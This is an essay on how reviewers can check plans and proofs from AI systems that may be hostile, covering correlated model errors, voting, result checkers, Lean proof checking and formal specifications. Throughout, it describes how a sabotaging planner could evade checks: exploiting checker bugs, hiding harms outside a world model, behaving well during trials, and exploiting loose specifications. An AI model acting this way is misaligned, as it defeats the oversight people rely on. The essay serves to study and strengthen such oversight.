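Language models from different companies might seem more independent than students on similar courses, but they learn from much of the same text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

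P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model misses 10% of unsafe plans and another misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of unsafe plans. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 2.5%. In the worst case, the weaker model would catch nothing that the better one missed, and both would miss 5%.

Studies have found substantial correlations between the errors of different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models were also more correlated, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between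 the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, including GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The typical correlation between human forecasters' errors is 0.1 to 0.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and so outvoted the ones that were right.

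Mixing model families does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using both the models' answers and classifiers that read their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. According to the formula, part of the overlap comes from the error rates themselves, so a less correlated partner that makes more mistakes can leave the total overlap unchanged. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that both models judged true in their answers were false.

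They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. The rule that exactly one of the claims is true is a partial specification of a good answer. The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent with each other.

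These studies measured mistakes, mostly on questions with a known answer. They are weaker evidence about sabotage. There, the correlation could be lower if only one model is hostile, or much higher if several have learned to act on the same signal.

### Voting on a plan

A majority vote works only when honest answers can match, and honest plans for the hospital move would not match. Seven planners could easily produce seven different plans with one vote each, so the sabotaged plan would not stand out.

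The hospital could hold a separate vote on each decision, but the result may be a plan that none of the planners would accept. Suppose that moving intensive care and maternity on the same day requires an extra night crew, and that three honest planners propose the following:

| | Intensive care | Maternity | Extra crew on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | Saturday | Saturday | Yes |
| Planner 2 | Saturday | Sunday | No |
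| Planner 3 | Sunday | Saturday | No |
| Majority | Saturday | Saturday | No |

Each planner's proposal is safe, but the majority version moves both wards on Saturday without the extra crew. This can happen because the decisions depend on one another but are voted on separately. A program could reject combinations that break the staffing rule, but only if somebody had written the rule down.

Alternatively, several models could read one finished plan and vote on whether it is acceptable, which at least gives them a yes-or-no question. Their vote then stands in for the missing test for acceptable plans, and its value depends on how well the models can judge what the hospital wants and on how many errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

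### Punishing faults that people recognize

Some designers have tried to enforce rules by relying on people to recognize violations. On many blockchains, operators deposit digital tokens as security and lose them if they break the rules, a penalty known as slashing. Software can impose this penalty only for faults that it can verify. In a white paper for the EIGEN token, Eigen Labs proposes extending slashing to faults that people can verify but software cannot.

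The white paper divides faults by who can establish them:

- *Objective faults* have a mathematical proof. An operator who signs two conflicting records has left both signatures as evidence. In the hospital, a plan that books one lift for two patients at the same minute would be a fault of this kind.
- *Intersubjective faults* are those on which "any two reasonable, observant humans will agree". If an operator reports that one bitcoin is worth one dollar, no proof inside the blockchain can refute it, but anyone who follows the market knows that it is false. The hospital's equivalent might be a plan that leaves 200 patients without a single senior nurse.
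- *Faults that nobody outside can attribute* are visible only to the victim. If the operators who store the pieces of a secret collude to read it, the owner may find out, but outsiders can't tell whether the owner is lying. A planner's deliberately distorted estimate of one patient's risk would probably belong here, except that even the victim might not notice.

Eigen Labs rejects the simplest way to punish an intersubjective fault, which is to slash whoever disagrees with the majority of operators, because a dishonest majority could then take the honest minority's deposits. It also rejects a fixed committee of judges, which could abuse its power in the same way. It proposes instead that a challenger put up some of its own tokens and create a new version of the token in which the accused operators' deposits no longer exist. Each holder then decides which version to treat as genuine. The accused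 lose their deposits if holders adopt the new version, and the challenger loses the tokens it put up if they ignore it.

This design still requires a good deal of specification. People have to agree on the rules in a setup phase, and according to the white paper, each service should state "without any ambiguity" when an operator counts as malicious. The design removes only the need for a computer to apply those rules. That is useful for a false bitcoin price, where the rule is clear and only the evidence lies outside the blockchain. The hospital has the opposite problem, because its reviewers can read the whole plan but have no complete set of rules to apply to it.

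Eigen Labs has a commercial interest in the proposal, since the white paper promotes the company's own token. The argument rests largely on an analogy with Ethereum, a blockchain whose users can abandon a version that corrupt operators control. The design moves the decision from the operators to everyone who holds or accepts the token, a larger group that is harder to corrupt, but a dishonest majority is still a danger. If most of them profit from the fault or can't follow the dispute, they may keep the old version, and the honest challenger pays. Anyone can look up the price of bitcoin, but few people can judge whether a night roster is dangerous, and experienced doctors might disagree.

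## Is it enough to specify which results are acceptable?

Replay and voting compare one machine's behavior with another's, but some tests check only the result. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that 8,633 is not prime. Computer scientists have found similar tests for much harder problems, and none of them requires specifying how an honest producer behaves.

### Checking answers instead of programs

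In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan addressed users who can't prove that a program is correct but can check each answer it gives. The definition, which Kompella and Adleman (1991) reproduce in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, starts from a problem π that has a correct answer π(*x*) for every input *x*. *P* is any program that is supposed to solve the problem and always halts. A *program checker* is a second program, which receives an input *I* and a number *k* that sets the level of confidence. It may toss coins and call *P* on inputs of its own choosing, and it must meet two conditions:

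- If *P* answers every input correctly, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If *P* answers *I* incorrectly, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

These conditions are a form of completeness and soundness. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* describes program checking as an application of interactive proofs, the theory of provers and verifiers. The second condition covers every program, including one written by an adversary. But it assumes that *P* always gives the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't cover a stronger adversary that adapts its lies to the checker's earlier questions.

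A checker could meet both conditions by running a program known to be correct and comparing the answers, but it would then need a reference program again. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. They also point out that a checker covers the whole computation, because it can catch a wrong answer whether the fault lies in the software, the operating system or the hardware.

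Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, the operation used in RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when *a*ᵇ is divided by *m*. Suppose a program reports that 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, although the true remainder is 5. The checker also runs the program on 3² and 3⁷, and it correctly returns 2 and 3. Since 3⁵ × 3² = 3⁷, the product of the first two answers should leave the same remainder as the third. But 4 × 2 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3, so at least one answer is wrong. The program could hide the error by returning wrong answers for the other powers too, so the full checker first uses random exponents to test that the program is right for most exponents. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows only with log log *b*, compared with log *b* for the fastest known way of computing the power.

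### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a result without questioning its producer. Suppose the producer multiplies two matrices, *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

The checker tosses a coin for each column of *C* to get a random list *r* of zeros and ones. It then multiplies *r* by *B* and the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is the true product, the two always match. Here there are four possible lists:

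| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test finds this error half the time, and it finds an error in any wrong matrix, of any size, at least half the time. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. If two lists differ only in the coin for column *j*, the *i*th entry of *Dr* differs by *d* between them, so it can't be zero for both. At least one list in every such pair therefore exposes the error, and a random trial misses it with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

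For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. The supplier must deliver *C* before the checker tosses the coins. If the supplier knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of *C*.

The only specification in this test is the equation *C* = *AB*. The supplier may have used a fast algorithm, a slow one or a guess.

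### Programs that come with a proof

Checking a program from a stranger is harder, because the program may do damage only in circumstances that no test run produces. With *proof-carrying code*, the stranger must attach a mathematical proof that the program obeys a safety policy. The receiving computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The software that finds the proof may be large and unreliable, but the receiver doesn't have to trust it, because a small checker can verify the finished proof.

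In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues built such a checker for the Sparc processor. Their policy is that a program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. To state this precisely, they defined the step the processor takes from each possible state of its registers and memory. A state has no next step if the next instruction is illegal. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next step, wherever in memory the program starts.

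Users of this system have to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for the Java systems that ran downloaded programs at the time. Of those lines, 1,865 specify what safety means, more than all the other components combined. Only 105 state the policy itself, while 1,465 describe the processor. All of these lines have to come from a trusted source, because a supplier who could choose the definitions could provide a valid proof of an irrelevant theorem.

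Appel and colleagues described only some of the processor's instructions and treated all others as illegal. This omission therefore causes some harmless programs to be rejected but doesn't let in any unsafe ones. The policy still only partly specifies a good program, since a tax program can stay within its memory range and calculate the wrong tax.

### Voting machines that may run any software

A proof checker is given everything it needs, but whether an election result is correct depends on what thousands of people chose in polling booths. If a voting machine stores votes only electronically, faulty or malicious software can change them without leaving any evidence. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a requirement to rule this out. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, calls a system *software independent* if an undetected fault or change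 in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the announced result. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". To test a system, Rivest imagines an adversary who can secretly replace all of its software, and the system fails if that adversary could change the outcome without fear of detection.

The usual way to achieve this is with paper ballots. Voters mark them by hand, a scanner counts them, and officials keep them. Auditors then check that the scanner's records add up to the announced result, draw some ballots at random, and compare each with the scanner's record of it. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they keep drawing ballots until the chance that the audit would accept a wrong winner is below an agreed limit.

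For example, suppose the scanner reports that Alice beat Bob by 51,000 votes to 49,000. If Alice did not win, the scanner must have misreported at least 1,000 of the 100,000 ballots, because switching a vote from Bob to Alice changes the margin by two. If the auditors compare 300 random ballots, the chance that they miss every misreported ballot is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If they find a discrepancy, they check more ballots, and if necessary all of them.

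Whoever writes the voting software may know exactly how the election audit works, as long as they can't predict which ballots the auditors will draw. Rivest (2025), in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, says that even a foreign country or one of the candidates could supply the software, provided officials audit the result. Such an audit often examines 0.1% to 10% of the ballots.

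*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the definition and finds gaps in it. Taken literally, the original wording accepts a system that rejects every result, because it has no penalty for false alarms. It also accepts an audit that compares a single ballot, though such an audit would have had only a 1% chance of exposing the fraud against Bob. The paper therefore measures two risks against the worst possible software: ε, the chance of rejecting a correct outcome, and δ, the chance of accepting a wrong one. Rejecting results by tossing a biased coin gives ε + δ = 1, so the paper requires a sum below 1. A risk-limiting audit with a 5% limit achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, and a full hand recount makes both zero.

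These figures assume that everything except the voting software works as it should. Officials must keep the ballots safe, decide correctly who may vote, and carry out the audit honestly. The auditing software must also work, although Jamroga and colleagues argue that anyone who doubts it can write a new version from the public description. In one of their examples, a trusted official privately counts the paper ballots and compares the total with the computer's. This system is software independent, but the official could announce a false result. Paper that a machine prints for the voter to confirm is weaker evidence than a ballot marked by hand, because studies have found that voters rarely check it.

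### Why nobody has to trust an AI's proof

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its AI model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one found a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. Claude's proof has 13 million lines, far too many for anyone to check that way. Dozens of copies of Claude, working largely on their own, wrote it in 11 days.

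The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed proofs by AI as malicious. A malicious proof might hide a gap behind a placeholder, add a convenient axiom, change what the words in the theorem mean, or attack the computer that processes it.

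To guard against all of these, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. A person writes the theorem, without a proof, in a separate trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles the AI's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof from the sandbox as data.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic, goes through the proof again from the beginning.
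5. Comparator confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted statement already existed in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have checked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was working on a different formal proof of the theorem, compiled Claude's code, ran comparator on it, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out". He needed no information about Claude's training or motives. To deceive everyone, Claude would have needed a bug in the checking tools, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof.

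AI agents are very good at finding such bugs, including in Lean's kernel, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean therefore now comes with four additional kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's checking method is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof.

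In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody had read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical exported proofs, and that one of the additional kernels checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

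The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. This fairly describes most people, since they rely on whoever ran the checks. But the authority is the checker and its users, not the AI, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

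The guarantee applies only to the formal theorem. Lean does not check whether the theorem is the one its users meant, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that a valid Lean proof does not show that the written argument behind it is correct. Mathematicians would also like to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the checks don't help with that. But if they want to know only whether it is true, any valid proof will do, however strange, and the rules of Lean are a complete result specification.

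### Which parts of a hospital plan could reviewers check?

The hospital could check whether its move is feasible in the same way, using a program that tests whether a finished plan has suitable beds, enough nurses and no clashes over the lifts. The number of orders in which the 400 patients could move has 869 digits, but checking one plan for clashes means comparing at most 79,800 pairs of patients, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

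For some requirements, the planner would have to supply evidence, like the stranger who attaches a proof to a program. Suppose the plan must survive any one of 12 listed breakdowns in any of the 48 hours of the weekend. The reviewers could ask for a backup schedule for each of the 576 cases and run their program on every schedule. The planner could even prove that its plan is the fastest possible. For example, if 96 patients need the bed lift, which takes six an hour, every plan must take at least 16 hours, so no plan is faster than one that takes exactly 16.

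The hospital has to supply the checking program and data such as the speed of the lift, just as a person has to write the theorem for comparator. Any plan that then passes the check is feasible according to the hospital's figures, whether or not the planner was honest. The objection therefore fails for this part of the task, because nobody needs to say how an honest planner would have found the plan.

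The hospital also wants the move to be good for its patients, but it has no formal test for that. Suppose one feasible plan moves the frailest patients first, while the staff are fresh, and another moves them last, after healthier patients have exposed any problems in the new wards. Doctors could argue for either. A program can decide between them only after somebody has chosen what to measure and how much extra waiting a given reduction in risk is worth. Blum's definition doesn't help with that choice, because it takes the correct answer π(*x*) as given.

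Election auditors would have the same difficulty if they had to judge whether voters chose well. Rivest notes that software might influence voters by displaying one candidate's name slightly more brightly. Software independence doesn't cover this, because the correct outcome is "not well defined" until the voter has made a choice. A planner that explains the options to the hospital's managers could similarly influence what they want, and checking the finished plan against their stated wishes would not reveal this.

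The managers also want to be sure that the plan contains no hidden harm that will appear later. They may be able to define such harm precisely but not check for it in time. For example, the number of patients who die within 30 days of the move is well defined, but the reviewers need an answer on Friday, before anyone has moved. An election audit avoids this problem because the ballots already exist when the auditors arrive.

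The reviewers could instead use a model of the hospital, as Appel and colleagues used a model of the Sparc processor, and demand a proof that the plan causes no harm in the model. But engineers design a processor to match its published description, and patients weren't designed to match any description. A hostile planner would choose a harm that the model leaves out. If the model covers only beds, lifts and staff, for instance, the plan could pass even if it keeps an old maintenance account open for a month after the ward computers switch over, and an intruder might use that account in the third week.

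The reviewers could reject every action their model doesn't describe, as Appel and colleagues did with unlisted instructions. That would exclude the maintenance account, along with many sensible precautions that nobody thought to include. It would not help if the model described an action but got its effects wrong, for example by treating a 3 a.m. transfer as no riskier than one at noon.

Moving a single ward as a trial would provide some evidence, at least about harms that appear quickly. But Rivest warns that test runs are unreliable against malicious voting software, which may be able to distinguish a test from a real election. A hostile planner could likewise make sure that the first ward's move went well.

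## Can the intended meaning of a task be written down precisely?

The hospital's checking program can enforce only the requirements someone has written into it. Language models can now draft formal requirements quickly, so some researchers hope to close much of the gap between what people mean and what a computer can check. Critics think no written text can close that gap for tasks in the open world.

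### From a request to a test

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who wants a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes code for the first reading without asking, and a user who wanted the second may not notice. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI systems to translate such requests into specifications that a computer can check. This translation is called *intent formalization*, and its products range from light to complete:

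- A *test* gives one input and the output the user expects, such as 1, 3, 4 for the list above.
- A *code contract* is a condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs, for instance that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- A *logical contract* is a condition on all possible inputs. A separate program, called a verifier, has to prove that the code meets it.
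- A *domain-specific language* is a notation for one narrow kind of software. A description in it is complete enough for a compiler to generate correct code from it.

Lahiri surveys early experiments along this range. Contracts written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. The 3DGen system translated the prose of internet standards into a domain-specific language and produced verified code for reading 20 network formats.

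Another system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to confirm or reject a particular output. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it shows the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. A user who rejects this output rules out every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

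Most of these results come from short, self-contained problems. Some involve models as old as GPT-4, so current systems would probably do better. But Lahiri considers the main difficulty to be that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and better models don't remove that difficulty.

Researchers can at least test a specification before anyone writes the program. They collect inputs with correct outputs, which the specification should accept, then make the outputs wrong and count how many it rejects. Expert reviewers had rated as "strong" a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists and nothing to appear twice. Automated testing showed that it was incomplete, because it accepts an empty result even when the lists share elements. A hospital would make the same mistake if it required only that every patient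 who moves arrives at a suitable bed, since a plan that moves nobody meets that rule.

This kind of testing depends on which wrong outputs people try. Lahiri wants them to resemble the mistakes that humans and AI systems naturally make. That makes sense for a fallible programmer, but a hostile planner would look for a mistake that nobody makes naturally.

TiCoder's method could help the hospital too. Suppose one rule is that no ward may be without a senior nurse. If one draft of the checking program applies this to empty wards and another doesn't, the system can show the managers a new ward with beds but no patients and have them decide whether it needs a senior nurse. Ten independent ambiguities of this kind allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings, and ten questions are enough to choose one. However, the system generates questions only where its drafts differ. If all the drafts share a misreading, the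 managers won't be asked about it, and a hostile planner that wrote the drafts could make sure they shared one.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians also have this problem, even though their language is more precise than that of hospital managers. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard immediately asked someone to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked the question in two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

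The question is which whole numbers are sums of different powers of given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. In the easier version, the powers include 1, the zeroth power of every number, so the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. For any power *N* in the list, the smaller powers of a given number *d* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, the smaller powers of 3, 4 and 7 together add up to at least *N* − 1. This leaves no gaps, so the sums reach every whole number. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, excludes the smallest powers, and the question is whether the sums still reach all sufficiently large numbers. The easy argument fails at the first step because the list now starts at 3 or higher.

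Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it in two problem collections in 1997, but called this pure speculation. If so, the formal statement matched the printed wording, which was itself wrong. The mathematician John Baez reports a clearer case, in which Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

Checking the proof could not have revealed either mismatch. Lean's kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement and uses no other information, so the result would be the same whichever question Erdős had in mind. Additional kernels would have the same limitation. Comparator compares the theorem with a trusted statement, but the mistake may be in that statement. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, calls agreement with the mathematician's meaning "the one thing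 a proof assistant cannot guarantee".

People can find such mismatches by reading the statement and comparing it with its sources. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because it fits on one line and every mathematician knows it. The hospital's requirements would fill many pages, and nobody has an older, trusted version to compare them with.

### Specifying effects on the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend formal guarantees from programs to their effects on the world. Their framework has three parts:

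- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

As with result checking, the guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone built the AI system.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Level 1 relies on human judges' intuitions. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the hospital's rule for ventilated patients. Level 4 uses logical formulas, but neural networks determine what a word such as "harm" applies to. A full account of what the hospital's managers want would need level 6, which consists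 of handwritten specifications of comprehensive properties, or level 7.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has disputed borderline cases. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for the substitute. One of their suggestions is a deliberately strict rule that guarantees safety but excludes many safe actions. A partial specification instead errs by allowing some unsafe actions.

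Their examples show how much the difficulty of specifying a task varies. If an AI system translates software into another programming language, the new program must do the same as the old one, and people can often state that requirement formally. Their specification for a medical diagnosis system is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which only restates the task in ordinary words.

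The world model is just as hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with *n* steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 400 patient transfers, that is about 67% if ε is 0.1% and 96% if ε is 0.01%. But ε has to hold for the steps the planner chooses, and the model's error rate on past transfers doesn't establish this if a hostile planner looks for steps the model gets wrong.

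They also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Even if so, the planner would have the accurate model, and the reviewers would still need one they could trust.

Language models can write formal world models, but a model that runs may not describe the intended situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five language models each formalized nine small games three times. Of the 135 results, 134 passed strict checks for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference version's structure exactly, even allowing for different names. The average score for structural agreement was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

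Some mismatches may be harmless, because the score also falls when a model describes the same game in finer detail. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts, while the much older Llama 3.3 matched it nine times, which is hard to explain by ability alone. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Still, almost every result passed the consistency checks, so passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

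The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program in this area that Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, the program now focuses on mathematical tools and has chosen cybersecurity as its first application. It made the change because AI was advancing faster than expected and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program therefore also funds ways to help people state their goals and to show them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

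### Objections to writing it all down

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that the guarantees of Dalrymple and colleagues still depend on the chosen specification and world model. Every proof about a physical system has this dependence, including the proof that a program stays within its memory on a Sparc processor. It is a serious weakness only where the specification or the model is doubtful.

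Biology is such a case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what much of human RNA does. This is a strong argument against trying to prove that a DNA sequence will never harm anyone, but a much weaker one against one of the modest projects that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers can specify the list exactly, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. The hospital's rules protect its patients in the same limited way.

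Großmann also points out that people can easily reconstruct their intentions after the fact and call almost any bad outcome "unintended". This is a problem for reviewers who rely on the managers to recognize a breach. If a patient dies during the move, the managers may sincerely believe afterwards that they never wanted to move anyone so ill, although they would have approved the transfer beforehand. The reviewers should therefore ask the managers before the move and show them the risks along with the schedule.

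Großmann's argument from computational limits is less convincing here. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given requirement, but the reviewers don't need one, because they can require the planner to supply a proof with each plan and reject any plan without a proof.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives three philosophical reasons why no fixed specification can capture human values. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality can't be weighed on a common scale. And a capable AI system changes the world until the words in its specification no longer fit.

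The argument about choices applies to systems that learn values from behavior. It is weaker when the managers write their own requirements, because nobody has to infer what they want. They can set minimum standards for both safety and dignity without a common scale, but the lack of one matters when they have to choose between a safer plan and a kinder one that both meet every minimum.

The argument about change applies even to a single weekend. Suppose the planner proposes that every patient wear a location tag so that families can find them. The hospital wrote its rule on confidential records before anyone had thought of tags, so the rule doesn't settle who may see the locations. The managers can add a rule when they notice the problem. Spizzirri regards such revisions as an improvement but not a full remedy, because the specification is fixed again until the next revision. He accepts, however,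 that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded task under outside supervision. The hospital move nearly fits this description, unless the planner is hostile and hides the situations that call for a new rule.

### Specifications in ordinary language

AI companies also write specifications that no program can check. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. These documents cover far more situations than any formal specification, but somebody has to interpret them.

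Anthropic and OpenAI now leave more of the intended meaning to their models' judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI made these changes because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

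Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how consistently AI models interpret a model spec. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Three AI evaluators, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read OpenAI's full Model Spec and judged whether answers from five of the company's models complied with it.

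Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as violations or unclear cases, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, or 72% on average. Some of this agreement is luck, because evaluators who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

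κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec did not settle whether an omission can violate a requirement to be factual. Reviewers of a hospital plan would face the same question if the planner left out a risk without saying anything false.

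Small differences in the rules for counting violations can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most. All five models' answers were judged problematic for 9.7% of these requests when a majority of evaluators had to object, and for 49.4% when one evaluator's objection was enough.

Evaluators can also agree that answers comply when the answers aren't equally good. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternatives, but the evaluators judged all the answers compliant.

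These figures probably overstate the disagreement on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to make values conflict. The evaluators are 2025 models, and OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The comparison involved only AI evaluators, so it doesn't show how often people would disagree. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that where principles conflict or leave gaps, the annotators and training algorithms that rank a model's answers have wide discretion. A hostile planner could exploit the same discretion by choosing a plan that reasonable evaluators would disagree about.

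### How much of the hospital's meaning is checkable?

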